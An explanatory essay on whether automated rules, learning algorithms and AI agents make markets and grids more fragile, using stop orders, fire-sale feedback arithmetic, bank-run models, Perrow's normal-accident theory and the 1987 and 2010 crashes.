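# Does removing human discretion make financial and infrastructure systems more fragile?

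## What does it mean to take human discretion out of a system?

Financial markets, power grids and computer networks handle many problems automatically. A device or program detects that a price, voltage or traffic load has moved too far, then chooses a response and carries it out before anyone has judged whether it will help. One of the simplest examples is the stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, investors generally use these orders to limit a loss or protect a profit on a stock they own.

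Suppose an investor places a stop order to sell a share if its price falls to $50. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, explains in its guide *Stop Orders* that when the share touches $50, the stop order becomes an order to sell at the best price available, which in a fast market may be well under $50. The sale is triggered whether the price fell because of fraud at the company or in a dip that reverses the same afternoon, and the investor cannot undo it. If the market is already falling hard, the sale may push the price down further. Because of these risks, the NYSE, Nasdaq and BATS exchanges stopped accepting stop orders, though brokers may still take them.

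A trader in the order's place would see the price hit $50 and ask why. She might hold on or buy more if the cause was a false rumour, but she would sell all her shares if it was fraud. She might also get it wrong and talk herself into keeping the shares until they were worthless, which is the kind of loss a stop order is meant to limit.

Unlike the order, the trader has discretion, meaning the power to judge a case on its circumstances and depart from the usual response. The order is an automated decision system, a device or program that chooses and carries out an action without a person approving it. The person who picked the $50 also used judgement, but she did so earlier, when she knew less about the fall that would eventually come. Much of the dispute about automation concerns what is lost by deciding earlier.

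Fragility is the tendency of a system to turn a shock of a given size into a disproportionately large loss. It is easily confused with how often the system fails. Suppose the staff of an exchange handle every problem by hand and make ten mistakes a year, each costing $1 million. Automation cuts that to one failure a decade, costing $60 million. The average yearly loss falls from $10 million to $6 million, but the worst single loss is sixty times larger. If the shock that triggered it was no bigger than those that used to cost $1 million, the exchange has become more fragile, even though it fails less often and loses less money on average. We can therefore infer little about fragility from a long record without failures, or about whether automation was worthwhile overall from one large crash.

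Some losses stay where they started. A systemic shock is a disturbance that spreads from one part of a system to many others. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific advisers of the EU's financial-stability watchdog, trace such spreading in finance to five sources:

- institutions that owe money on demand while holding assets they cannot sell quickly;
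- many institutions facing the same risk;
- chains of claims between institutions;
- vital services with very few suppliers;
- heavy borrowing.

None of the five needs a machine. Whatever automation does, it does to a system that could already break.

### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and AI agents

"Automation" covers devices that have little in common. A fixed rule ties an input to an action its designer specified in advance. A stop order is one such rule. A protection relay follows another, disconnecting electrical equipment when voltage, current or frequency leaves set limits. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes the early rule-based systems in finance as generally easy to interpret, but rigid and in need of a lot of supervision.

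A learning algorithm works out from data which response goes with which input. Nobody writes the rule it follows, and often nobody can determine afterwards what the rule is. The algorithm can adjust its response to far more circumstances than a designer could list, but the data it learned from limit what it can recognise.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval. Aldasoro and colleagues describe current agents as a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues) with added planning, long-term memory and tools, which may include the ability to run code or place trades. They also call older high-frequency trading programs "autonomous trading agents", but those programs lack the planning ability of the new systems and belong with the fixed rules and learning algorithms.

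Human discretion can be taken out of a system in two ways: a stop order removes it entirely, while an AI agent takes over some of it. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may differ from traditional algorithms because it can play a key part in discretionary decisions, perhaps with little or no supervision. In a speech covered by The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most present uses involve limited autonomy, but that agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. The difference matters because rigidity is a fair criticism of a stop order but may not apply to an agent, while criticism about speed can apply to both.

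People can also keep different amounts of control over the same machine. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and may intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. A stop order moves from the second state to the third when the price touches $50, because the investor can cancel it before then but not after.

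Real arrangements combine these. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for finance, issued final guidance that asks firms to define when an AI agent must get human approval. Under the guidance, as described in InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), oversight should increase with the importance and risk of the use, and should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. An agent might therefore need human approval for a large trade but not for a small one. The draft had encouraged firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*, the board dropped that comparison because agents do not reason as people do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. Discretion may therefore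 lose some of its usefulness when it passes from a person to an agent.

### The argument that automation makes shocks worse

Researchers and regulators have argued most explicitly in finance that removing human discretion makes systems more fragile. *How artificial intelligence is transforming finance* (2025), IESE business school's summary of a longer report, lists reduced discretion in smart contracts among the things that may amplify financial shocks. A smart contract is code stored on a blockchain that executes an agreement automatically once set conditions hold. The argument depends on four premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

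One way that removing human discretion could make a system more fragile is that the system reacts before people can exercise judgement. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits out of banks faster than the banks can respond. Good evidence would be event logs showing that the damage was complete before anyone responsible could have acted, preferably along with a similar shock that moved more slowly and did less harm. If the losses built up over hours while people watched, speed did not cause the harm.

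The second premise is that the system meets a situation its designers did not foresee and responds as if they had. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025), the report behind the IESE summary, argues that smart contracts can endanger the whole financial system when markets are under stress, because the code cannot weigh the circumstances and its automatic demands for more collateral may cascade from one firm to the next. Its example of an AI-driven contract is a mortgage. Strict enforcement by software can deter borrowers from defaulting when they could pay, but in a recession it may produce more defaults among people who have lost their income.

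Little of this depends on AI. Early smart contracts were fixed rules, and Nick Szabo, who conceived them, gave the vending machine as a primitive example. Foucault and colleagues suggest human override options, but also renegotiation clauses that take effect when, for example, interest rates or house prices move, and such a clause is just a better rule. Whether better rules are enough depends on how many contingencies a designer can list, and Foucault and colleagues doubt that even the most sophisticated code can cover them all. Learning algorithms have a similar problem because, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, data on extreme events are scarce or missing. The premise gains support when an investigation finds that every device worked as specified, in conditions the specifications didn't cover, and that a person with the same information would have acted differently. It loses support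 if the device was broken or if well-informed people made the same choice.

Another premise, and the one officials raise most often, is that many systems react alike. This is called herding, where many decision-makers take the same action at the same time. Barr spoke of traders who rely on a small group of AI models with overlapping training data. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Cecchetti and colleagues connect uniform models to four of their five sources of systemic risk, but these connections are their own judgement and do not establish how large each effect is.

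Strictly speaking, the premise that automated systems act more alike than people do is not about discretion. A thousand agents that learned from the same data could each weigh the circumstances carefully and reach the same conclusion. People can do this too, and Cecchetti and colleagues remark that risk managers all learn the same theory from the same textbooks. Supporting the premise therefore requires evidence that automated systems move together more closely than people do in comparable conditions, not just that many of them sell together. A market where different firms' programs took opposite sides of the trade would be evidence against it.

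The last premise is that nobody is left with the time or authority to stop the reaction. Time and authority are separate, and a stop order removes the authority. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19* reminds brokers that once the stop price is reached, they must execute the order fully and promptly at the current market price. A broker who is sure that the fall is a blip must sell anyway. People may also stop using authority they still formally have. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which people start out sceptical of algorithms, come to trust them blindly, and then oversee them less. The premise would be supported by an operator who saw the problem but lacked the time, the controls or the permission to stop it. An operator who had all three and did nothing, or who intervened and made things worse, would be evidence against it.

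### The argument for the automatic reaction

Defenders of automation can argue that the danger is feedback, meaning reactions that add to the disturbance that triggered them, and that people can produce it as well as machines can. Automatic reactions can also oppose a disturbance. A standing order to buy at $45 is as mechanical as a stop order to sell at $50, but it holds the price up. The governor on a power-station turbine lets in more steam when the grid's frequency falls, which helps bring the frequency back up. Neither the buy order nor the governor involves any discretion at the moment of action. A simulation can test this defence for a given device by running the same shock with the automatic reaction on and then off, and comparing the losses. If the loss grows as more of the devices react, the defence fails for that device.

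They can also point out that a bank run is itself an exercise of human discretion. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, depositors normally ignore their bank's health because deposit insurance and regulation make attention unnecessary. Then something alarms them, they move their money somewhere safer, and the bank cannot meet the withdrawals because it has lent the money out for years. Each withdrawal may be sensible. Depositors had been calm largely because of insurance, which is a promise fixed in advance. The argument from panic is strong if markets and banks without automation collapsed just as steeply after equally small shocks, but weak wherever people held on or bought while the programs were selling.

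Some events also end before a person can act. A protection relay has a fraction of a second to isolate a short circuit before the equipment burns, so requiring human approval would leave the equipment unprotected. One can check whether this reason for removing discretion applies in each case by comparing the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible damage with the time trained people need to notice, diagnose and respond. It doesn't apply where they have half an hour.

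Learning algorithms also need more than speed. Aldasoro and colleagues say that AI has the advantage over people where feedback comes quickly and relevant data are digital and plentiful, which is why autonomous systems are found mainly in areas such as high-frequency trading. Because crises are rare, an algorithm that outperforms people on ordinary days has had few chances to learn how to respond to them.

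Another argument for rules is that people exploit discretion when they expect a lenient response. Foucault and colleagues examine this problem using contingent convertible bonds, a form of bank debt that turns into shares, or loses value, if the bank gets into serious trouble. A regulator may decide when that point has come, or the contract may set a share price that triggers the conversion automatically. The regulator may hesitate for fear of unsettling markets or of the political consequences of declaring a bank to be in trouble. Banks can foresee this hesitation and take bigger risks in the hope of rescue.

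The automatic trigger removes the hesitation but creates another danger. As the share price nears the threshold, investors sell to avoid the coming dilution of their holdings. Their selling lowers the price and triggers the conversion early, at a bank that might not have needed it. Every investor could be selling at their own full discretion, but the fixed rule gives them all the same reason to sell at the same time.

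The spiral that Foucault and colleagues describe comes from a theoretical model. They also say that research on smart contracts has not yet compared, in theory or in data, the situations that call for firm commitment with those that call for flexibility, so they reason mainly from older studies of corporate governance. Choosing between the triggers on evidence would require following similar banks towards the threshold, some with a regulator deciding and some with a fixed price trigger. The study would have to compare both the risks the banks took beforehand and the losses at the end.

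## How can instant reactions that are each sensible make a shock worse?

Investors who sell to avoid a bond's conversion can cause it, even though each sale makes sense for the seller. Sensible sales can also make a price fall worse when there is no trigger price, as long as the falling price gives people a reason to sell. A common reason is that they have borrowed money.

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million from its investors and $80 million of borrowed money. Under a fixed rule, its shares may be worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall by 2%, to $98 million, the fund still owes $80 million, so its own money shrinks to $18 million and it may hold only $90 million of shares. The 2% fall therefore forces it to sell $8 million worth, about 8% of its holdings. The sale is prudent, because a fund that ignored its losses might soon be unable to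 repay its lenders.

Limits like this are called leverage caps. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) notes that they may reflect a fund's own caution or a regulator's demand. When one fund sells to stay under its cap, the price drops and other funds that own the same shares go over theirs. The result is a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and forces others to sell, even if the funds have never lent each other money.

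Banks face similar limits. They could in principle raise new money instead of selling assets, but according to *Playing with Fire?* (2024), issuing new shares is usually too expensive in such a situation, so they sell to avoid regulatory penalties or liquidation. *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) describes fire sales as an unintended consequence of capital rules and says such selling amplified losses on a large scale in 2008. A sale forced by a leverage cap has the same effect on the price whether a risk manager or a program carries it out.

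### How a fall feeds on itself

How far the price falls depends on how much the funds sell for each 1% fall and how much selling it takes to lower the price by 1%. Suppose the funds together sell $5 billion for each 1% fall, and that $10 billion of selling lowers the price by 1%. The $5 billion is roughly what funds holding $125 billion of shares would have to sell under the cap above. Each 1% fall then causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%.

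That 0.5 is the loop gain, the further disturbance that a system's reactions add for each unit of disturbance. If bad news lowers the price by 2%, the funds sell $10 billion of shares, which lowers it by another 1%. That fall makes them sell $5 billion more, which lowers the price by another 0.5%, and so on. The falls of 2% + 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … add up to 4%.

The general formula takes one step. Call the initial fall s, the loop gain g and the total fall T. The total consists of the initial fall plus whatever the reactions add, which is g times the total:

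T = s + gT, and therefore T = s / (1 − g).

If twice as many funds follow the rule, they sell $10 billion for each 1% fall and g is 1. The 2% fall now causes another 2% fall, which causes another, and the price never settles. In practice, the fall would stop when the funds had nothing left to sell or someone else started buying. If g is above 1, each round of selling is larger than the one before.

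The same increase in g also does more damage when g is closer to 1. After a 2% shock, raising g from 0.1 to 0.2 deepens the total fall from 2.2% to 2.5%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 deepens the fall from 10% to 20%. The number of rule-following funds in a market could therefore grow for years with little visible harm, and then a small further increase could make the market very fragile.

The formula assumes that the funds keep selling the same amount for each 1% fall and that the price always responds in proportion. More elaborate models drop some of these assumptions. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) also models rounds of selling, but it tracks each institution's remaining shares and accumulated losses, and the price depends on everything sold so far. The results depend on the assumptions, so the percentages here illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the danger in any real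 market.

### Speed, uniformity and missing buyers

Buyers who think the shares are cheap can offset part of the forced selling. If they buy $3 billion for each 1% fall, net sales with the original funds are $2 billion and g drops to 0.2. With twice as many funds, net sales are $7 billion and g is 0.7.

| Funds sell for each 1% fall | Others buy for each 1% fall | Loop gain | A 2% shock ends as |
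|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | nothing | 0.5 | 4% |
| $10 billion | nothing | 1 | no resting point |
| $5 billion | $3 billion | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 0.7 | about 6.7% |

Doubling the number of funds that follow the rule makes the market more uniform but doesn't make any fund faster. Without buyers, a fall that would have stopped at 4% now continues indefinitely. If the additional funds had followed a rule to buy $5 billion for each 1% fall, they would have cancelled the selling and the price would have stayed 2% down. The number of automated funds is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from all of them selling.

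Losing buyers can do the same damage even if no new sellers appear. The $3 billion of buying that offsets the forced sales disappears, and the market may also become shallower, so that it takes less selling to move the price. If $5 billion of selling now moves the price by 1%, the original funds have a loop gain of 1. According to *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, markets are often too shallow to absorb large forced sales without big price moves. Others in the market may also take a fire sale as a sign that something is wrong with the asset, which makes the fall worse. Buyers can also become sellers. In the 2010 flash crash, as *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* recounts, other traders absorbed the selling at first and then amplified and spread it.

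The formula doesn't include speed, so a loop gain of 0.5 would turn 2% into 4% whether each round took a second or a month. But speed affects who can act before the price settles. Suppose each round of selling takes one second and the buyers need five. With the original funds, the price has fallen 3.9% by the time the buyers arrive, nearly the full 4%. With twice as many funds, it has fallen 12% and is still falling. If each round took a minute instead, the buyers would arrive in time for the first round, and the price would fall 2.5% with the original funds and about 6.7% with twice as many.

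Late buyers may push the price back up, but the funds that sold at the bottom have already taken the loss. Slower selling helps only if something useful happens in the extra time. To establish that speed caused the damage, an investigator would therefore need to show both that programs sold within milliseconds and that buyers, or others able to help, arrived too late.

### Fast reactions that oppose the disturbance

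Standing buy orders have the opposite effect to the funds' sales. If these orders total $5 billion for each 1% fall and there are no forced sellers, the loop gain is −0.5 and a 2% shock ends as a fall of about 1.3%. The orders work better the sooner they take effect.

Correcting slowly can be worse than correcting quickly, even if the operator is careful. Suppose the voltage on a power line drops to 2% below its proper level. Every minute, an operator reads a meter and adjusts the voltage by the full gap it shows. If the reading is up to date, one adjustment fixes the problem.

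Now suppose the reading is a minute old. Her first reading dates from before the drop, so she does nothing. The next one shows the voltage 2% too low, so she raises it by 2%, which restores it to the right level. But the reading after that still dates from before her correction, so she raises the voltage by another 2%, making it 2% too high. When the meter shows this, she lowers the voltage and overshoots in the same way. The voltage keeps swinging between 2% too low and 2% too high. The swings would die out if she corrected only half the gap each time, and grow if she corrected by more than the gap.

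A program with the same stale readings would produce the same swings, but a person is more likely to react late. This is one reason Spain's use of manual voltage control matters in studying its 2025 blackout.

The first thing to establish about an automatic reaction is therefore whether it opposes a disturbance or adds to it, and only then how fast it is. Making a reaction faster usually helps if it opposes the disturbance, and is at best harmless if it adds to it. But a designer can't always settle the direction of a reaction in advance, because one meant to oppose a disturbance can add to it by arriving late. The operator's second correction opposed the gap on her meter but added to the actual gap on the line.

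### The choice to run or stay

The funds in the example had to sell, but institutions that have a choice can also produce a cascade, because it often makes sense to leave when others are about to. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) studies this decision with a game-theoretic model, in which each institution's best action depends on what the others do. The AI in the model chooses how to respond to the circumstances, so it is closer to a learning algorithm or an AI agent than to a fixed rule.

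Each institution either stays or runs, which means selling or withdrawing its money. Running has a payoff of zero. Staying always costs c, and it earns a larger amount, b, if the system survives. The system's strength, θ, is the share of institutions that can run without bringing it down. If θ = 0.3, the system survives when up to 30% of them run and collapses when more do.

An institution that stays while the others stay gains b − c. If too many others run, it loses c and would have been better off running too. Each institution that leaves makes leaving more attractive for the rest, which economists call strategic complementarity. Institutions also have a reason to sell early, before other sales push the price down. They can all therefore run without panicking or being mistaken about the facts.

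The outcome depends on what the institutions know. Suppose each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, and consider one whose estimate leaves it undecided between running and staying. It can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates, so it treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance that the share is small enough for the system to survive is then θ. Staying earns bθ − c on average, which is zero when θ equals c/b. Institutions therefore run if their estimate of θ is below c/b and stay if it is above.

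If staying costs 4 and can earn 10, the threshold is 40%. A system that could survive the departure of 35% of its institutions is below that threshold, so nearly all of them leave and it collapses. It would have survived if they had all stayed.

The effect of AI depends on what we assume it changes. If it only gives institutions more accurate estimates, the threshold doesn't move, because c/b doesn't depend on their accuracy. In this part of the model, better information therefore makes runs more abrupt but not more common. With rough estimates, some institutions would misjudge a slightly weak system and stay, but with accurate ones almost all of them leave together.

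If the AI systems all use the same data, the institutions no longer have separate estimates, and each knows what the others have seen. The single threshold disappears, and for any θ between 0 and 1, everyone staying is a stable outcome and so is everyone running, because no institution gains by acting differently from the rest. A system with θ = 0.35 might now survive, while one with θ = 0.8 might collapse. Shared data make the outcome harder to predict, but the model doesn't determine how often the bad outcome will occur. Danielsson and Uthemann also observe that institutions with diverse views absorb shocks, much as the bargain hunters did in the fund example.

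The result about speed needs two more quantities. Let µ be the share of institutions that use AI, all of which can get out in time, and let p be the chance that an institution run by people can. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ].

The part in square brackets is the share of would-be runners who get out before the outcome is settled. If c/b stays at 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI, 0.3 with AI at half the institutions, and 0.4 with AI at all of them. A system in which every institution uses AI therefore has to be twice as strong to avoid a run as one in which none does.

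But the formula also implies that slowing people down, meaning a lower p, lowers the threshold and makes a collapse less likely, because their withdrawals come too late to do any harm. This fits awkwardly with the surrounding argument about the danger of AI that is faster than people, since slowing people down widens the gap in speed. It happens because people in this part of the model can only withdraw. If some of them were buyers or lenders who would have come to the rescue, their slowness would do harm, as it did when the buyers needed five seconds.

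Restoring discretion may not prevent cascades, because every institution in the model already weighs the circumstances and chooses the best action available, and the system can still collapse. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) make a related distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk. Exogenous risk can be measured from past prices, and AI is good at measuring it. Endogenous risk comes from the way institutions respond to each other and appears only under extreme stress, which is rare. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems facing each other to run pre-emptively much as people do, and perhaps more readily. They also urge authorities to use several AI systems trained on different data, because an authority that relies on the same system as the market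 may spot a weakness only after a crisis has started.

AI agents could also react to each other directly. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), models a group of agents in which the chance that one acts depends on what the others are doing. The total harm has to be consistent with the reactions it causes, just as T had to equal s + gT. This harm grows with a "social multiplier", which rises as the agents defer more to their peers.

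If agents defer to each other more under stress, as Nagaraj and Lee allow, they may start to move together even when no common shock has hit them. In the fund example, g would rise during a crisis, so someone who measured it on quiet days would underestimate the danger. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real agents for later work. Their paper therefore explains how such a cascade could arise, but not how likely it is.

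### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a response prepared in advance addresses only half of the problem, even though it seems necessary when a cascade leaves no time to think. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and most of the systems he had in mind combine human operators with devices that follow fixed rules.

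In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches the next too fast for anyone to intervene. This is different from having a high loop gain. A disturbance with a loop gain of 0.2 may die out in a second and do little damage, while one with a loop gain above 1 may grow over months, leaving plenty of time to stop it.

Perrow paired tight coupling with interactive complexity, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define as the potential for unplanned interactions that people can't see or can't immediately understand. They give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of parts interacting badly. The spacecraft's legs produced a false signal when they unfolded during the descent. Following its specification, the software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines. The lander crashed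 even though its legs and software had both worked correctly.

The dilemma arises in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so people need to carry out a prepared response immediately and without argument. Complexity produces situations that whoever wrote the plan couldn't foresee, so people close to the trouble need to work out what is happening and depart from the plan. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. He concluded that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, and that society should do without the ones whose accidents would be catastrophic.

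An automatic device carries out its prepared response and can't improvise. That can go badly wrong, but so can leaving the decision to people. At Three Mile Island, according to Dulac and colleagues, the operators contributed to the accident by following their training. In other cases, operators prevented an accident by ignoring procedures. Added safety equipment can also cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

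In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and two or more failures still interact in an unexpected way. By that standard, he counts neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima as one. A disaster at a complex plant therefore does not by itself support his theory, because carelessness may explain it.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, replied that some organisations combine preparation with local judgement. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard US aircraft carriers. They found that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flight operations at once if he sees a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong, and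 his superiors often congratulate him publicly if he is right.

The crew can exercise this discretion because they train constantly and check each other's work. For each landing, sailors set four engines that control the cables that catch the aircraft, and up to a dozen people may listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, with about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the whole US fleet had six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. When one carrier lost two weeks of training to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw greater risks to its crew and equipment. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019) summarises Karl Weick's more general lesson from such organisations as a need to match the complexity of a system with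 more complexity among the people who run it.

These observations support the view that trained people can make good decisions quickly, but they are weaker as a reply to Perrow. Dulac and colleagues object that carriers and air traffic control, another system in the research, are not tightly coupled. A carrier in peacetime can delay aircraft or send them elsewhere. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered only parts of larger organisations, and that flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks.

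Dulac and colleagues also point out that the sailor can stop a landing but can't order one. That makes his decision much easier than most, because an aircraft that breaks off its approach can usually come round again. A fund manager who refuses to sell doesn't have an equally safe option, because the fund's losses keep growing if she is wrong about the recovery. The authority to stop a process is most useful where stopping it leads to a safe state and there is still time to reach it.

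Another solution is to redesign the system. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) proposed splitting complex, tightly coupled systems into units with monitored links between them, and accepted that this would be less efficient. Dulac and colleagues also favour decoupling, but think Perrow gave up on dangerous systems too early because he considered backup equipment the only engineering remedy. Air traffic control already works this way. Rochlin and colleagues mention a fixed rule that keeps aircraft five miles apart, farther than strictly necessary. Controllers have no discretion over that distance, but the rule gives them time to use their judgment on everything else.

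## What did automated trading do in the crashes that have been investigated?

Perrow assumed that a cascade in a tightly coupled system leaves no time to think. In financial markets, investigators can check this against time-stamped trades. They have examined the trades in detail for the stock-market crash of October 1987, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 and the runaway orders of the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Researchers have partly reconstructed the wave of forced selling in cryptocurrencies on 10 and 11 October 2025. The programs at the centre of all four events followed fixed rules, so the events are only indirect evidence about learning algorithms and AI agents.

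### October 1987: a selling rule that many funds shared

Portfolio insurance was a strategy that pension funds and other institutions used in the 1980s to limit losses on their shares. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to hold in shares rather than cash at each level of the market, and the fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the official inquiry led by the banker Nicholas Brady, a typical model called for selling more than 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall.

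The firms that ran the strategy mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of shares. Their selling pushed the price of the futures below that of the shares. Traders called index arbitrageurs profited from the gap by buying the futures and selling the shares, which spread the fall from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

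By October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, after growing more than fourfold during the year. A 10% fall in the market would require the insured funds to sell at least $12 billion of shares. The strategy had also encouraged pension funds to buy more shares, since their managers expected to be able to sell quickly if the market fell.

The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders had expected. The news pushed up interest rates. The same day, members of a congressional committee moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of likely takeover targets collapsed. By Friday's close the market was down 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser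 told a client that its model required it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

The Task Force found that hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension funds understood the insurers' rule, noticed that the insurers had fallen behind in their selling, and sold ahead of them in the hope of buying back at a lower price. A fixed rule encourages this because outsiders can work out what trades it will require. A manager who might choose not to sell would have been harder to predict.

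On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and nearly $2 billion of shares. One of their clients sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million, before giving up at about 2 p.m. The market rallied for a while, then lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

Stale information added to the confusion that morning. Many shares had not yet opened for trading, so the published index still used their Friday prices and the futures looked far too cheap beside it. A Chicago Mercantile Exchange inquiry, in its *Final Report* (1988), also concluded that trading delays had distorted the gap between index and futures prices at the opening. Arbitrageurs sold shares in response to a gap that was partly false, as the operator had acted on an out-of-date voltage meter. When the shares opened much lower, the arbitrageurs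 realised their mistake and rushed to buy futures, which set off an hour-long rally.

The closest thing to an experiment came on Tuesday, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m. and cut most portfolio insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, the insurers sold again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that the rule was doing real damage, but the suspension also removed a cheap alternative to buying shares and hid a futures price that had been frightening investors.

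A longer recovery began at about 2 p.m., when large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. By the evening, companies had promised to buy more than $6 billion of shares. Managers made these decisions themselves, rather than following a program set in advance, because they thought their companies' shares were worth buying, or at least that the market needed reassurance.

How much of the crash portfolio insurance explains depends partly on the measure used. On Monday, portfolio insurers accounted for over 40% of futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. But sell programs by three insurers made up just under a tenth of sales on the New York Stock Exchange, and all insurers' combined sales in the two markets were about 15% of total trading there. The Task Force stressed a larger number, the $20 billion to $30 billion of sales that the formulas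 called for over the whole episode. Most of those sales never happened, and the ones that didn't could have lowered prices only by leading other people to sell or stop buying.

People also sold heavily for their own reasons. Among the large institutions in the Task Force's sample, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares in New York on Monday, and portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion. One mutual fund group accounted for about a quarter of all trading in the first half hour because its customers were asking for their money back. The London market had fallen 10% by midday local time, before New York opened, although some American fund managers were selling there to get ahead of the selling they expected in New York.

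Ruder (1988), then SEC chairman, called institutional selling the largest direct cause of the opening fall on Monday, October 19, 1987, but attributed the rest of the day's fall mainly to panic and a lack of buyers. The Los Angeles Times (1988) complained that the Brady report had won too little support on Wall Street. Grundfest (1988), an SEC commissioner who compiled a bibliography of the studies, described their analyses as conflicting.

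The best-supported reading is that the rule amplified a fall that would have happened anyway, though nobody has established by how much. The rule did not do this by acting too fast for people to intervene, since the fall lasted for days with a weekend in the middle. Staff and clients could choose not to follow the model, as the client who stopped selling at 2 p.m. on Monday did.

### 6 May 2010: a program that ignored the price

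The steepest part of the flash crash took about five minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Markets were already nervous that day about the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the investor as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

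The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target for the next minute rose from 900 to 9,000. The investor could instead have negotiated the sale with a large buyer, hired an intermediary or had a trader manage it.

The rule makes sense on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but it did not on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, at first bought what the program sold. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they then began to sell, and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. FIA, the futures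 industry's trade body, reports that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the average.

Selling therefore responded to trading volume as well as to price, and the program sped up just as buyers were disappearing. It completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally take up to five hours, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010). According to CFTC and SEC staff, when the same investor made a similarly large sale some months earlier, it combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Market conditions differed on the two days, so the comparison does not isolate the program's effect, but it does show that the investor had used a slower method before.

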